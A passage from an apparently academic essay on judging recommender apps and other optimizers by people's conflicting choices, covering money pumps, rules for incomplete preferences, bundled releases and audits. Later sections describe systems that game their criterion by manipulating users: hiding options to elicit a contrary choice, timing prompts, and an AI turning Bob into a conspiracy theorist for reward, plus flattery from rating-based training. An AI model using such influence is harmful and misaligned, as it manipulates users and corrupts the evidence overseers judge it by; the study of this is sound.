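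### Does it matter how extreme the option is?

P* does not capture the seemingly natural idea that a proxy does more damage the further it pushes someone. Suppose the options have a calm utility of 5 + t and a hurried utility of 5 − t. Each is unranked against S whenever t is above zero, so P* treats a mild trade-off, with utilities of 6 and 4, just like one with utilities of 1,005 and −995.

If layout A is available, with a utility of 6 in both frames, P* is less favourable to some milder options than to extreme ones. At t = 0.5, the option's utilities are 5.5 and 4.5, so A is better in both frames and choosing the option is a violation. At t = 1,000, A is no longer better in both frames, so P* doesn't rank the two. An optimizer that raises t can therefore turn a violation into an unranked move.

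We can distinguish mild options from extreme ones by adding lotteries. The table compares S with two lotteries that include a 1% chance of the option.

| Lottery | t = 1 | t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% chance of A, 1% chance of the option | better than S | unranked against S |
| 99% chance of D, 1% chance of the option | worse than S | unranked against S |

When t is 1,000, the first lottery has an expected calm utility of 0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × 1,005 = 15.99 and an expected hurried utility of 0.99 × 6 − 0.01 × 995 = −4.01. So even a 1% chance of the extreme option makes an otherwise clear improvement unranked. In general, for t of at least 1, the lottery with A is better than S only if the chance of the extreme option is below 1/(1 + t), which is 1/2 when t is 1 and 1/1,001 when t is 1,000. This limit doesn't depend on the units of either utility scale.

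This measures how much is at stake in the hurried frame, but it doesn't show that the extreme option is worse than the mild one. A lottery between D and the extreme option is worse than S only if the chance of the extreme option is below the same limit. A small chance of an extreme option can therefore also stop P* from ranking a bad layout as worse. An app that showed D on 99% of days would avoid a violation by showing the extreme option on the other 1%.

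The subscription discount that a person would demand when hurried gives a similar measure, and it would be far larger for the extreme option. But the same person might also pay far more for that option when calm. Subtracting the discount from the payment would require assuming that a dollar matters equally in the hurried and calm frames.

Calling the extreme option worse overall requires comparable units and a weight for each frame. If a point is worth the same in both frames and calm utility has weight w, moving from S to the option changes overall welfare by wt − (1 − w)t = (2w − 1)t. With equal weights, the change is zero however large t is. If w is 0.4, the move loses 0.2 points when t is 1 and 200 points when t is 1,000. If w is 0.6, it gains the same amounts.

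So a more extreme move increases both the possible loss and the possible gain, but its extremity isn't evidence of which will occur. Someone who wants above all to avoid a large loss can reasonably call the extreme move more serious, but that attitude to risk is an additional premise that doesn't follow from the person's conflicting choices.

Neth's work has the same division between what requires only a ranking and what requires more. Actual Balance, Neth's condition for a proxy to leave things worse than doing nothing, needs only an order of states. To measure how much worse, Neth assumes a utility function whose differences are meaningful, and defines two losses:

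- ideal proxy loss, which is the highest available utility minus the utility of the option that the proxy selects, and
- actual proxy loss, which is the utility of the starting point minus the utility of the option that the proxy selects.

The ideal loss from selecting B is 0 in the calm frame and 4 in the hurried frame. The actual loss is −4 in the calm frame, which is a gain, and 3 in the hurried frame. An analyst should report all four numbers instead of combining them into one total.

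### When models of a person disagree

Steiner's closing post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, calls the usual version of the law absolute Goodhart and proposes replacing it with relative Goodhart. In the relative version, we compare several acceptable models of the same person and look for optimization that makes the models diverge. In the feed example, the models could be calm and hurried utility.

Steiner illustrates this with ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate a meal 2 out of 10 and the other rates it 1,000 out of 10. The average rating is 101.8, so an optimizer that used the average would serve the meal. Steiner thinks averaging isn't sensible here because there is no single correct model. It might be sensible if exactly one model were correct and we didn't know which.

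According to Steiner, we shouldn't expect to find a wonderful world among the strange situations where all the models disagree. The idea that people have preferences breaks down there, and Steiner considers this bad. A commenter objected that every available option may be unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past and AI systems will invent new technologies. Steiner told the same commenter that a trustworthy AI would examine such situations and decline to go there. The AI can do this only if a more familiar option is available.

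Disagreement between models is too common to count as a failure by itself. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system can randomize freely, any two non-constant models that differ at all will show "divergence" somewhere, even if the optimizer has done nothing.

Steiner also assumes that people have preferences about how an AI should interpret them. They may want it to avoid situations where the models disagree, or to resolve disagreements in particular ways. Choices can reveal the first preference. If a person chooses familiar options over strange ones in every frame, P* ranks the familiar options higher, and pushing the person into the strange ones is an ordinary violation of P*. If the person chooses the familiar options only when calm, P* still doesn't rank the move. Relative Goodhart alone therefore shows a lack of guidance.

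Violating the preference about how to resolve disagreements comes closer to being a distinct failure. Someone might be content with layout B and still object that an app chose it for them by counting clicks. A ranking of layouts can't represent this objection unless the options describe how the person got each layout. If they do, "B, because I asked for it" and "B, because it gets clicks" are different options, and the person may consistently choose the first over the second. The proxy would then violate P* whenever the app used it to pick B but could have let the person ask for B.

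Bloggers have made a related argument about moral concepts, starting with the simpler concept of strength. Strong arms usually go with a strong grip, so we call people strong without saying which we mean. But the person with the strongest arms probably doesn't have the strongest grip. Happiness is similar. Everyone agrees that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in constant pain. But which country is happiest depends on whether we measure satisfaction with life, pleasant emotions or a sense of meaning.

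The argument is that we learn words like "happy" and "good" from ordinary cases, and many different rules fit those cases equally well. Two people can learn different rules and never notice, because the rules almost always agree. Utilitarians, religious believers and libertarians can all agree that theft from the poor is wrong, but if each could remake the universe according to their principles, the results might horrify the others. One person may also have intuitions that fit several of these rules, and would then find every extreme result repugnant in some way.

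The comparison with strength may understate the problem. If calm and hurried utility are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, layouts 4 standard deviations above the mean in calm utility will average 3.2 above the mean in hurried utility. Only about one in 20 million of them will be below the mean in hurried utility. Nearly all are therefore unambiguous improvements on an average baseline, though P* may not rank the best of them against one another. Extreme options become a serious problem when the correlation itself breaks down, so that the best result by one standard is terrible by another. The bloggers make this stronger claim about morality.

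How serious the gap is also depends on one's view of morality. Someone who believes in moral facts independent of our concepts will think there is a right answer about extreme cases even when people disagree. Pushing the world to an extreme could then be an enormous wrong that nobody can detect. Someone who thinks "good" means only what our concepts make of it may conclude that there is nothing more to find out. On either view, agreement about ordinary cases doesn't tell us how to judge extreme ones, but the proxy has failed only if the extreme result is worse.

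An option's extremity is some evidence of what causes a gap. A calm utility of 1,005 is almost certainly extrapolated from choices among ordinary layouts, since nobody has faced a layout that extreme. A person who picks B when calm might reject the option at t = 1,000 in both frames if they could see what it was like. P* would then rank S above it, and the move would be a violation, even though the extrapolated utilities didn't show one. Before treating an extreme option as a conflict between calm and hurried choices, an analyst should check whether the person has ever made those choices.

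## Checking sequences of choices as well as single steps

An app may change its layout dozens of times, and an analyst who compares each layout only with the one it replaced can miss a violation. In the news-feed example, P* doesn't rank B against the baseline S, or D against B, so an app that moves someone from S to B and later to D makes two unranked moves. But the person's utility falls from 5 to 4 in both frames between S and D, so D is worse than S.

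An optimizer that followed clicks alone wouldn't take this route, because B gets more clicks than D. In fact, no fixed proxy that passes the first test, which requires it to reverse no ranked pair, can lead an optimizer from S to D. If every move raises the score, D must score higher than S, which reverses their ranking.

The problem can still arise if the developers change the proxy. Suppose they first optimize calm utility, raising it from 5 to 9 by replacing S with B. A year later they switch to hurried utility. S and A are no longer available, so they replace B with D, which raises hurried utility from 2 to 4. Each proxy passes all three tests when used alone, but using one after the other leaves the person worse off in both frames.

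Two unranked moves can together cause a loss in both frames almost as large as the harm the first move does in its worse frame. Moving from S to B lowers hurried utility from 5 to 2, so B is unranked against a layout with a utility of 2.1 in both frames, which is 2.9 worse than S in each. Small moves can also add up. One change might add 1 to calm utility and take 2 from hurried utility, and the next might take 2 from calm utility and add 1 to hurried utility. Both moves are unranked, but together they lower each utility by 1, and ten such pairs lower each by 10.

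### Why unranked moves can add up

This happens because being unranked isn't transitive. The person prefers B to both S and D when calm, and prefers both of them to B when hurried, so neither is ranked against B. The person can still prefer S to D in both frames.

Bernheim and Rangel's theorem on chains does not apply here, because it covers only R′ steps. B is no worse than S under R′ only if the person is willing to choose B whenever they are willing to choose S, but when hurried they choose S and reject B. The move from B to D fails the same condition when the person is calm.

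Bernheim and Rangel also define a weaker relation, R*, which holds between x and y if the person would choose x in at least one welfare-relevant situation where y is available. R* relates every pair of options in at least one direction, but treating it as "no worse than" can leave a person worse off after a sequence of choices. B R* S and D R* B both hold, although S P* D. Someone who treated every R* step as safe could go from S to B to D and then pay a fee to return to S. If the fee lowers utility by half a point in each frame, S with the fee has a utility of 4.5 in both, which is better than D but worse than S without the fee, where the person started.

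### The money-pump argument

Philosophers use sequences like this to argue that rational preferences must rank every pair of options. In a money pump, an agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance every offer it would face. Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that incomplete preferences expose an agent to money pumps and are therefore irrational. The agent here could be an optimizer that treats the person's welfare relation as its own preferences.

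Suppose the agent can keep S or move on, and if it moves on, it must choose between B and D. Since B and D are unranked, choosing D seems permissible, but an agent that does so has given up S for something worse. Gustafsson argues that the mistake was moving on, not choosing D. By the time the agent chose D, S was no longer available, and only the remaining options should matter. Moving on could lead to something worse than S but not to anything better, so a cautious agent would keep S.

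Gustafsson then designs a pump that exploits this caution. In a version that uses our layouts, the agent faces up to four choices in order:

1. Take S with a fee that costs half a point in each frame, or move on.
2. Take S with a fee that costs one point in each frame, or move on.
3. Take B without a fee, or move on.
4. Take B with a fee that costs half a point in each frame, or keep S for free.

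We can work backwards from the last choice. B with a fee has utilities of 8.5 and 1.5, so it is unranked against S and the agent might choose either. At the third choice, moving on could therefore lead to B with a fee, which is worse than B, but not to anything better than B, so a cautious agent takes B. The second choice is then between B and S with the one-point fee, which are also unranked, so the agent might pay the fee. At the first choice, moving on could therefore lead to S with the one-point fee, which is worse than S with the half-point fee, but not to anything better. The agent pays half a point for S, which it could have kept for free by moving on three times and then choosing S.

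For Gustafsson, it doesn't matter how often anyone would face such an odd series of offers, because the argument is about whether the preferences are rational. The argument also doesn't help an analyst decide how to rank B against S, because ranking B either above or below S would stop the pump.

### Rules that avoid the loss

The simplest protection is to keep the current option unless a better one is available. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, argues that agents who do this can avoid harm even if their judgments are incomplete. An agent that starts with S refuses B and never reaches D. It needs no memory or foresight. Since every move is an improvement and P* has no cycles, the agent never ends up with something worse than an option it held earlier.

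People who follow this rule can look inconsistent. Someone who has S keeps it when offered B, and someone who has B keeps it when offered S. Mandler's *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005) had already linked incomplete preferences with choices that are intransitive but rational. In the later work, Mandler argues that the rule also produces the endowment effect, in which people value something more once they own it. *Choices without preferences* (2025) also uses incomplete preferences to explain a range of well-known behavioural anomalies. An analyst who finds that someone's choices depend on the default layout therefore shouldn't assume a mistake, because the person may be responding sensibly to a gap in their preferences.

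The rule can miss improvements. Suppose the app can reach A only by first moving to B, perhaps because A reuses code written for B. An agent that refuses every unranked move stays at S, even though A is better than S in both frames.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes a different rule, under which an agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent can leave S for B, but must then refuse D, because D is worse than S. Accepting this rule means rejecting Gustafsson's premise that only the remaining options should matter. Thornley defends the rule by arguing that it only breaks ties. B and D are unranked, so refusing D doesn't require the agent to act against any of its preferences.

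The agent does have to remember S after S is no longer available. If the welfare relation is transitive, the agent can forget any rejected option that is worse than another rejected option, since anything worse than the forgotten option is also worse than the better one. In the earlier invented model with two independent frames, an agent that had turned down a million options would need to remember only about 14 of them on average.

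Memory isn't enough if the rule forbids every option that remains. This happens if the app retires B after the person has left S, so that only D is available. Thornley therefore assumes that the agent knows which options will be available later and moves on only if it can reach one that isn't worse than the options it gives up.

Thornley's proof that the rule never conflicts with the agent's preferences also assumes that those preferences are transitive, but P* may not be. In the earlier three-option example, a is better than b and b is better than c, but a and c are unranked. Suppose an agent has turned down a and must choose between b and c. The rule forbids b because it is worse than a, so the agent must choose c, even though c is worse than b.

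Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* avoids this by having the agent compare whole plans. At each choice, the agent rules out any outcome that is worse than another it can still reach, along with any it ruled out earlier, and picks freely among the rest. In the three-option case, it would have chosen option a at the start. If it can keep S or move on to a choice between B and D, it rules out D immediately and ends with S or B.

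Petersen proves that an agent with this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, including in many cases where it is uncertain about later events. The proof requires only that no cycle of "at least as good as" steps contains a strict improvement, not that the ranking is transitive. Bernheim and Rangel point out that R′ meets this condition whenever the person chooses exactly one option in every situation, so the results for known outcomes apply even where P* isn't transitive.

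The table shows where each rule can lead from S if the app first offers B, then offers another layout only to agents that accept B.

| Rule | If D follows B | If A follows B | What the agent must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any layout that isn't worse than the current one | S, B or D | S, B or A | the current layout |
| Keep the current layout unless offered a better one | S | S | the current layout |
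| Never choose anything worse than a layout already turned down | S or B | S, B or A | every layout turned down |
| Compare whole plans | S or B | B or A | every layout to come |

Only the last rule both avoids D in one case and guarantees that the agent doesn't settle for S in the other. It is also the hardest to follow, because developers rarely know which layouts they will invent next year. Petersen's version for unforeseen options also requires memory, because the agent must not pick an option if it knew that it could have had a better one earlier.

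### Do the gaps last?

If an agent needs such rules to avoid losses, it may come to behave as though its preferences were complete. This possibility matters to Thornley, who wants to use preference gaps to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. Writers on AI safety often cite theorems as showing that an agent must maximize expected utility or risk choosing something worse than it could have had. Thornley argues that none of them shows this. Some don't concern such losses, and the one that comes closest, the Complete Class Theorem, assumes complete preferences.

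Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents have a reason to fill their gaps anyway. In their example, John and David share a pizza and accept a swap only if both prefer the new topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either, so pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy are related like S, D and B. John would refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy, and David would refuse to swap anchovy for pepperoni, so they can miss a route from mushroom to pepperoni that would please both.

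John and David could agree in advance that John will sometimes accept anchovy in place of mushroom, and that David will sometimes accept pepperoni in place of anchovy. With the right probabilities, they end up with anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. In the feed example, a similar agreement might move 10 percentage points of probability from D to S and leave B's probability unchanged, which would raise expected utility by 0.1 in both frames. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps like these in its preferences has an incentive to commit to more complete ones.

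The argument is presented as intuitive rather than rigorous. It assumes that John and David agree about which offers are likely, and that they ignore the future when swapping pizzas but plan for it when making the agreement.

Thornley replies that the loss comes from refusing every unranked swap without looking ahead, not from the preference gaps themselves. An agent that knows S will follow B can move from D to B and then to S without filling any gap. An agent that doesn't know this may miss the improvement, but it is also unaware of any reason to change its preferences. A designer with more foresight might still change them on its behalf.

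Wentworth answered that an agent may plan ahead without knowing which offers it will get. Thornley responds by treating the move as a lottery. Suppose an agent at D can move to B, where it then gets S with probability q and otherwise stays at B. The expected calm utility is 9 − 4q and the expected hurried utility is 2 + 3q. If q is above 2/3, both are higher than D's 4, so the agent should move. If q is lower, D and the lottery are unranked, and Thornley doesn't count staying at D as a mistake.

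One commenter found this unsatisfying, since moving to B leads either to S, which is better than D, or to B, which isn't worse. Thornley showed that preferences form a cycle if the agent always prefers a lottery that can turn out better and never turns out worse, as this objection suggests it should. If small bonuses and fees leave S and B unranked, the agent would prefer B to a coin toss between B with a fee and S with a bonus, and prefer that coin toss to S. It would also prefer S to a coin toss between S with a fee and B with a bonus, and prefer this second coin toss to B, so B would be better than itself.

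Wentworth also objected to Petersen's rule, arguing that an agent that chooses a plan at the start and sticks to it will then behave as if it had complete preferences that favour the plan. Petersen thinks this confuses what the agent does with what its preferences require. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water may pick the hay at random. Once it starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it prefers hay to water.

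Petersen also proves limits on how far gaps can close when unforeseen options appear. If the options fall into groups, with every pair ranked within a group and no pair ranked between groups, at least one option from each group always remains open to the agent. In the feed example, S, A and D form one group and B forms another, so the agent can always pick either A or B. This result doesn't cover every set of layouts. Layout F, with utilities of 7 and 4.5, is better than D but unranked against S, so D would have to share a group with both F and S, which can't be in the same group.

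Petersen seems right that avoiding losses doesn't require complete preferences. But Wentworth's objection points to a problem for anyone who studies an app's records. Suppose an app has switched from showing S to showing B, and refuses to switch to D because D is worse than S. The refusal depends on the app having once shown S, but an analyst who sees in the records that the app keeps B whenever D is available might conclude that B is better than D for the person.

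### Losses hidden by bundling

Combining changes can hide a loss caused by one of them. Suppose the developers release the redesign that turns S into B together with a new advert that lowers utility by 1 in both frames. The redesign alone changes the utilities by +4 and −3, so the whole release changes them by +3 and −4. The result is the earlier layout with utilities of 8 and 1, which we can call K. K is unranked against S but worse than B.

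If the developers had added the advert to S without the redesign, the person would have had utilities of 4 and 4, and P* would have ranked the result as worse. When the advert is bundled with the redesign, the same loss does not make P* rank the release as worse.

Broome discusses a similar problem in *Weighing Lives*, where he asks whether adding a person to the population can be neutral. He calls neutrality "greedy" when it means unranked, because a neutral change combined with something bad can be neutral overall.

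The redesign can hide quite large losses. If the advert lowers utility by L points in each frame, the release changes calm utility by 4 − L, so P* can't rank it as worse than S unless L exceeds 4. A more extreme redesign could hide a larger loss. An optimizer that earns money from adverts would therefore have a reason to bundle them with changes that make calm and hurried choices conflict.

Bundling can also hide gains. If the redesign came with a fix that added 1 point in both frames, the person would have utilities of 10 and 3. The combined release would still be unranked against S, even though the fix alone would be an unambiguous improvement.

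An analyst can expose the hidden loss by comparing K with B, which is the same release without the advert. Choosing K is a violation if the developers could have released B instead. If the redesign needed the advert's revenue, the choice was between S and K, which P* doesn't rank.

Removing one change at a time may not be enough. Suppose that a release contains three changes whose effects add up:

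| Change | Calm utility | Hurried utility |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign | +4 | −3 |
| Longer headlines | +1 | −2 |
| Shorter articles | −2 | +1 |
| All three | +3 | −4 |

From S, this release also gives utilities of 8 and 1. Leaving out the redesign gives 4 and 4, leaving out the headlines gives 7 and 3, and leaving out the shorter articles gives 10 and 0. All three versions are unranked against the full release. But leaving out both the headlines and the shorter articles gives B, which is better than the full release. The analyst therefore has to consider combinations of changes, and a release with ten optional changes has 1,024 possible versions. If the effects add up, the analyst can calculate all their utilities from the ten separate effects. If the changes interact, some combinations will need their own trials.

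### Auditing a sequence

An analyst can check for both problems as follows:

1. List every layout the app has used, along with the alternatives the developers could have chosen at each stage.
2. Compare each layout directly with every earlier option on the list, including those that are no longer available.
3. Divide each release into changes that the developers could have made separately, and compare the release with versions that leave some of them out.
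4. Before approving an unranked move, check which options it will remove and what is likely to replace the new layout.

The second step takes more work than checking each change. An app that has used 20 layouts has made 19 changes, but there are 190 pairs to compare, before counting the alternatives. The analyst can't compare only consecutive layouts and infer the rest, because P* may not be transitive. The comparisons assume that the app hasn't changed how the person chooses along the way.

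Gustafsson's point about sunk costs doesn't count against the second step, because the analyst is judging the whole sequence, which began when S was available. If S is gone, it may be reasonable to ignore it when choosing between B and D, since considering it won't restore it. When the analyst reports that D is worse than S, they should say whether the developers can still restore S, because the remedy depends on that.

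Comparing layouts can miss harm along the way. If an app moves someone from S to D for six months and then to A, the person ends up with a better layout than S but spends six months with a worse one. If this matters, the analyst should treat whole histories as the options and compare "six months of D, then A" with "six months of S, then A".

Suppose an app moves from S to K and then to D. The welfare criterion doesn't rank K against either S or D, so checking each change separately reveals no problem. The audit finds that D is worse than S, and that K is worse than B, which the developers could have chosen by leaving out the advert.

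## Checking whether the optimizer alters the choices behind the criterion

An analyst who audits a sequence of layouts has to assume that the person kept choosing in the same way. An app can break this assumption because it can influence the person whose choices the analyst uses to judge it. It can avoid a violation without giving the person a better layout, either by changing the frame in which they choose or by leading them into a choice that contradicts an earlier ranking. This can happen without the developers intending it, because an app that tries many screens and keeps those that raise its proxy may find both methods by trial and error.

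Bernheim and Rangel weren't writing about optimizers, and applying their definitions to one in this way seems to be new.

### Influence through frames

Suppose the news-feed app lets the person choose among all four layouts. The person picks B when calm and A when hurried. B gets 30 clicks and A gets 12, so an app that optimizes clicks may learn to open the layout picker on quiet Sunday mornings and never during the commute.

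Bernheim and Rangel showed that a change of frame alone never makes anyone unambiguously better or worse off, so the app's timing can't count against the app under P*. This holds only if both choices are welfare-relevant.

That condition limits what an app can do without it counting as a violation. Suppose a countdown timer panics people into picking D. If the analyst admits choices made under the timer, P* no longer ranks A above D. If the analyst excludes them, it still does, so moving someone from A to D is a violation. Bernheim and Rangel suggest excluding situations that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker", which would include the timer.

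The complaint about asking on a Sunday morning, though, is that the app decided when to ask, not that the time confuses anyone. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe a similar problem for AI systems that learn what to maximize while already maximizing it. In their example, a child chooses between banking and medicine by asking one parent and adopting the answer. The mother will say banking and the father will say medicine. The child can earn a reward of 10 by wanting to be a banker and becoming one, but only 1 by wanting to be a doctor and becoming one, so a child who maximizes reward asks the mother.

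Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the learner's actions can change which reward function it should expect to learn. They call it "uninfluenceable" if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the learner can't control. For example, if the learner can ask either of two parents and the parents always agree, asking either one reveals what both think.

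The calm and hurried frames are like parents who disagree. An analyst could stop the app from choosing between the frames by requiring it to ask at random times. But Armstrong and colleagues show that a process can be unriggable and still open to manipulation. In one of their examples, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse this rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process is unriggable, but the agent can now succeed by losing on purpose. Similarly, an app that asks at random times might still influence the answers by what it shows just before asking.

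### Deleting a ranking with one choice

Suppose the app now shows A, and the developers start optimizing advertising revenue, which is higher under S. Moving the person from A to S is a violation because A is better in both frames. The person has picked A over S on all 500 recorded occasions. The developers then hide A behind three menus and leave S one tap away, and the person taps S once. If the analyst counts this choice, P* no longer ranks A above S, and the switch to S becomes a move between unranked options.

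The 500 earlier choices don't outweigh the exception, and later choices of A can't restore the ranking. However, the 500 choices also prevent P* from ranking S above A. The app can therefore remove a ranking that counts against it, but it can't produce one in its favour unless someone discards the older evidence.

A single choice can remove several rankings. If the person picks D from the full menu, the criterion no longer ranks A or S above D. That choice and the choice of S over A together remove all three rankings in the feed example. If P* ranks n options from best to worst, the person can remove every ranking by picking each option except the best once from the full menu. With 20 layouts, 19 choices would remove all 190 rankings.

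An app might not need to persuade anyone to make a contrary choice, because a person who is asked often enough will eventually make one by mistake. Someone who taps the wrong button 1% of the time has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 choices, and a 99.3% chance in 500. An analyst could ignore contrary choices until they exceed 5% of the choices in some frame, which would filter out most mistakes. But this would also ignore some genuine choices, and an app that can induce one contrary choice may be able to induce many.

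The usual reason for discarding a choice is that the person misunderstood the options, which applies to the hidden menu only if the person didn't realize that A was still available. Bernheim and Rangel go a little further in their work on addiction, citing evidence that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when the user encounters cues associated with the drug. They would discard choices made around those cues and rely on others, such as commitments made in advance. Their approach still requires evidence of a fault in how the person processes information. If months of exposure simply give someone a taste for S, they may understand both layouts and still choose S.

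### Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an AI system that can change the preferences by which a person judges it. The person's "cognitive state" includes any beliefs, emotions and preferences that affect their judgments. Each state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one state to another.

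In their main example, an AI decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob gives the first exposure a score of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each later exposure a score of +100. If the AI does nothing, Bob returns to his natural state. Suppose that the AI maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time. If it influences him at every one of H steps, the total is

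−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

If inaction scores zero, influence matches it after two steps and is optimal over any longer horizon. Over ten steps, the AI scores 800 by doing something Bob initially wanted it never to do.

Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's problem is ambiguous because never showing him conspiracy theories is best under his natural reward function, while always showing them is best under his influenced one. The feed example is ambiguous too, since B is best when the person is calm and A when they are hurried. But normative ambiguity concerns only which option is best, so an ambiguous problem can still involve some violations. In the feed example, both of the person's utility functions still rank A above D.

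The numbers don't show which version of Bob the AI should obey. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure. For instance, the AI might encourage Bob to take up running, which he hates at first and then loves.

They compare eight objectives that an AI could pursue when preferences change.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
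|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person's at each moment | it pays to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | the person's at the end | influencing Bob pays even over a single step |
| Initial reward | the person's at the start | it can lock in early views |
| Natural-shifts reward | what the person's would have been without the AI | the AI can't help them improve on those views |
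| Constrained real-time reward | the person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | inaction is the only optimal policy in most of the examples |
| Myopic reward | the person's at the next step only | it can favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | one that the designer considers correct | the designer has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | every one the person could come to have | sometimes only inaction is acceptable |

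Recommenders trained to maximize total engagement roughly follow the first objective. Training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers resembles the second, which may help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

Shortening the horizon doesn't reliably prevent influence. An AI that looks only one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob under real-time reward, but it may show a user clickbait, which scores well now and makes the user trust its recommendations less later. Ignoring later preferences doesn't prevent influence either. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that follows his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he then scores every step −10.

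The last objective in the table depends on a condition that Carroll and colleagues call "unambiguous desirability". A policy π meets it if, for every reward function the person could come to have,

expected reward from π ≥ expected reward from inaction.

ParetoUD then chooses a policy that meets this condition and that no other such policy beats under one reward function without doing worse under another. If S is the baseline and calm and hurried utility are the only reward functions, showing A is unambiguously desirable, but showing B or D isn't.

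Requiring unambiguous desirability gives an optimizer less to gain from influence than forbidding only violations. Suppose the app creates a new frame in which S has utility 7 and A has utility 6. Moving someone from A to S was a violation but is now unranked, so the weaker rule would allow it. If A is the baseline, unambiguous desirability forbids the move both before and after the new frame is created, because the calm and hurried utilities are still higher for A. A new reward function only adds another requirement, so the app may even lose permissions. With S as the baseline, for example, it can no longer move people to A.

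This condition may allow very little. Bob's natural reward function penalises any exposure, so only inaction passes in his case. The condition also covers states that the person could enter but never has, so one strange state can block a change that the person would favour in every state they have been in. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, developers should consider whether to build the system at all.

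### Models that favour considered choices

Other researchers avoid this ambiguity by deciding in advance which choices count. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a media platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. Kleinberg and his coauthors model a platform that wants to help its users but treats the time they spend on it as evidence of what they want.

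Each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. After each item, the considered side still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. With probability p, the item appeals to the impulsive side, and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. For each item, the user also gives up whatever they could have gained by doing something else.

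Under these rules, the considered side wants 1/(1 − q) items in an average session, and the impulsive side then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p). Suppose each wanted item is worth 2 and the time spent on any item is worth 1.

| Feed | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Net value to the considered side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.9, p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| More tempting (p = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
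| More satisfying (q = 14/15) | 15 | 4 | 19 | 11 |
| Far more tempting (p = 0.95) | 10 | 19 | 29 | −9 |

The second and third feeds produce equally long sessions, so the platform can't tell them apart by session length, but one is much worse for the considered side than the original feed and the other is much better. In the last row, the considered side expects to lose from each visit, so the user stops coming and engagement falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly quit.

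They say that they treat the considered side's preferences as the user's "actual" ones. This is a reasonable assumption about crisps, but it ranks some options that P* would leave unranked. If an analyst also counts impulsive choices, and the impulsive side prefers the more tempting feed, P* doesn't rank that feed against the original. In the news-feed example, counting only considered choices would probably mean discarding the hurried ones, and moving from S to B would then count as an improvement.

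*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies what such users can do for themselves. In this model, the user's considered side decides whether to engage with an item, and their impulsive side decides for how long. The algorithm maximizes engagement and infers the type of user from the items they accept. Suppose tempting items hold someone for 10 minutes on average and valuable ones for 4. A user who accepts every valuable item must then accept fewer than 40% of the tempting ones, or the algorithm will get more of their time by showing tempting items.

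A user who refuses tempting items loses whatever value those items had, so refusing is worthwhile only for someone who looks far enough ahead. Shirali calls the minimum horizon the "burden of alignment". Users with shorter horizons end up serving the algorithm's objective. The burden falls considerably if users can signal that they don't want an item in a way that takes a little effort, such as an extra click. Shirali also assumes that users have true interests, which the considered side pursues.

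The model suggests that an app can also distort the evidence by basing later recommendations on each choice. Someone may turn down a video they would enjoy so that their feed doesn't fill with similar ones. If the analyst records this as choosing no video over the video, P* can't rank the video above no video. The analyst should describe the options more fully, as "this video and more like it" and "no video and fewer like it".

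### Evidence from chatbots and feeds

Recent experiments have found that exposure to an AI system can change what people choose or intend to choose later. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for the future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

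The effect also appeared among people who had originally chosen a human. If we treat the two questions as the same decision, anyone who switched has chosen each option over the other, so P* ranks neither above the other. But some of them may have switched because they learned something. People who talked to an AI found it more supportive and less judgmental than expected, and those who chose and got a human received less support than expected. An analyst who discarded the later choices as influenced would keep the less informed ones.

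Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Participants could say they would choose AI, a human, or both for discussing personal issues. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The study had no group without the chatbot, but the researchers assigned conversation topics at random. The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people given personal topics and fell by 1.2 points among those given impersonal ones, so what people discussed probably affected their choices. These are stated choices, and nobody tracked whom the participants later turned to for support.

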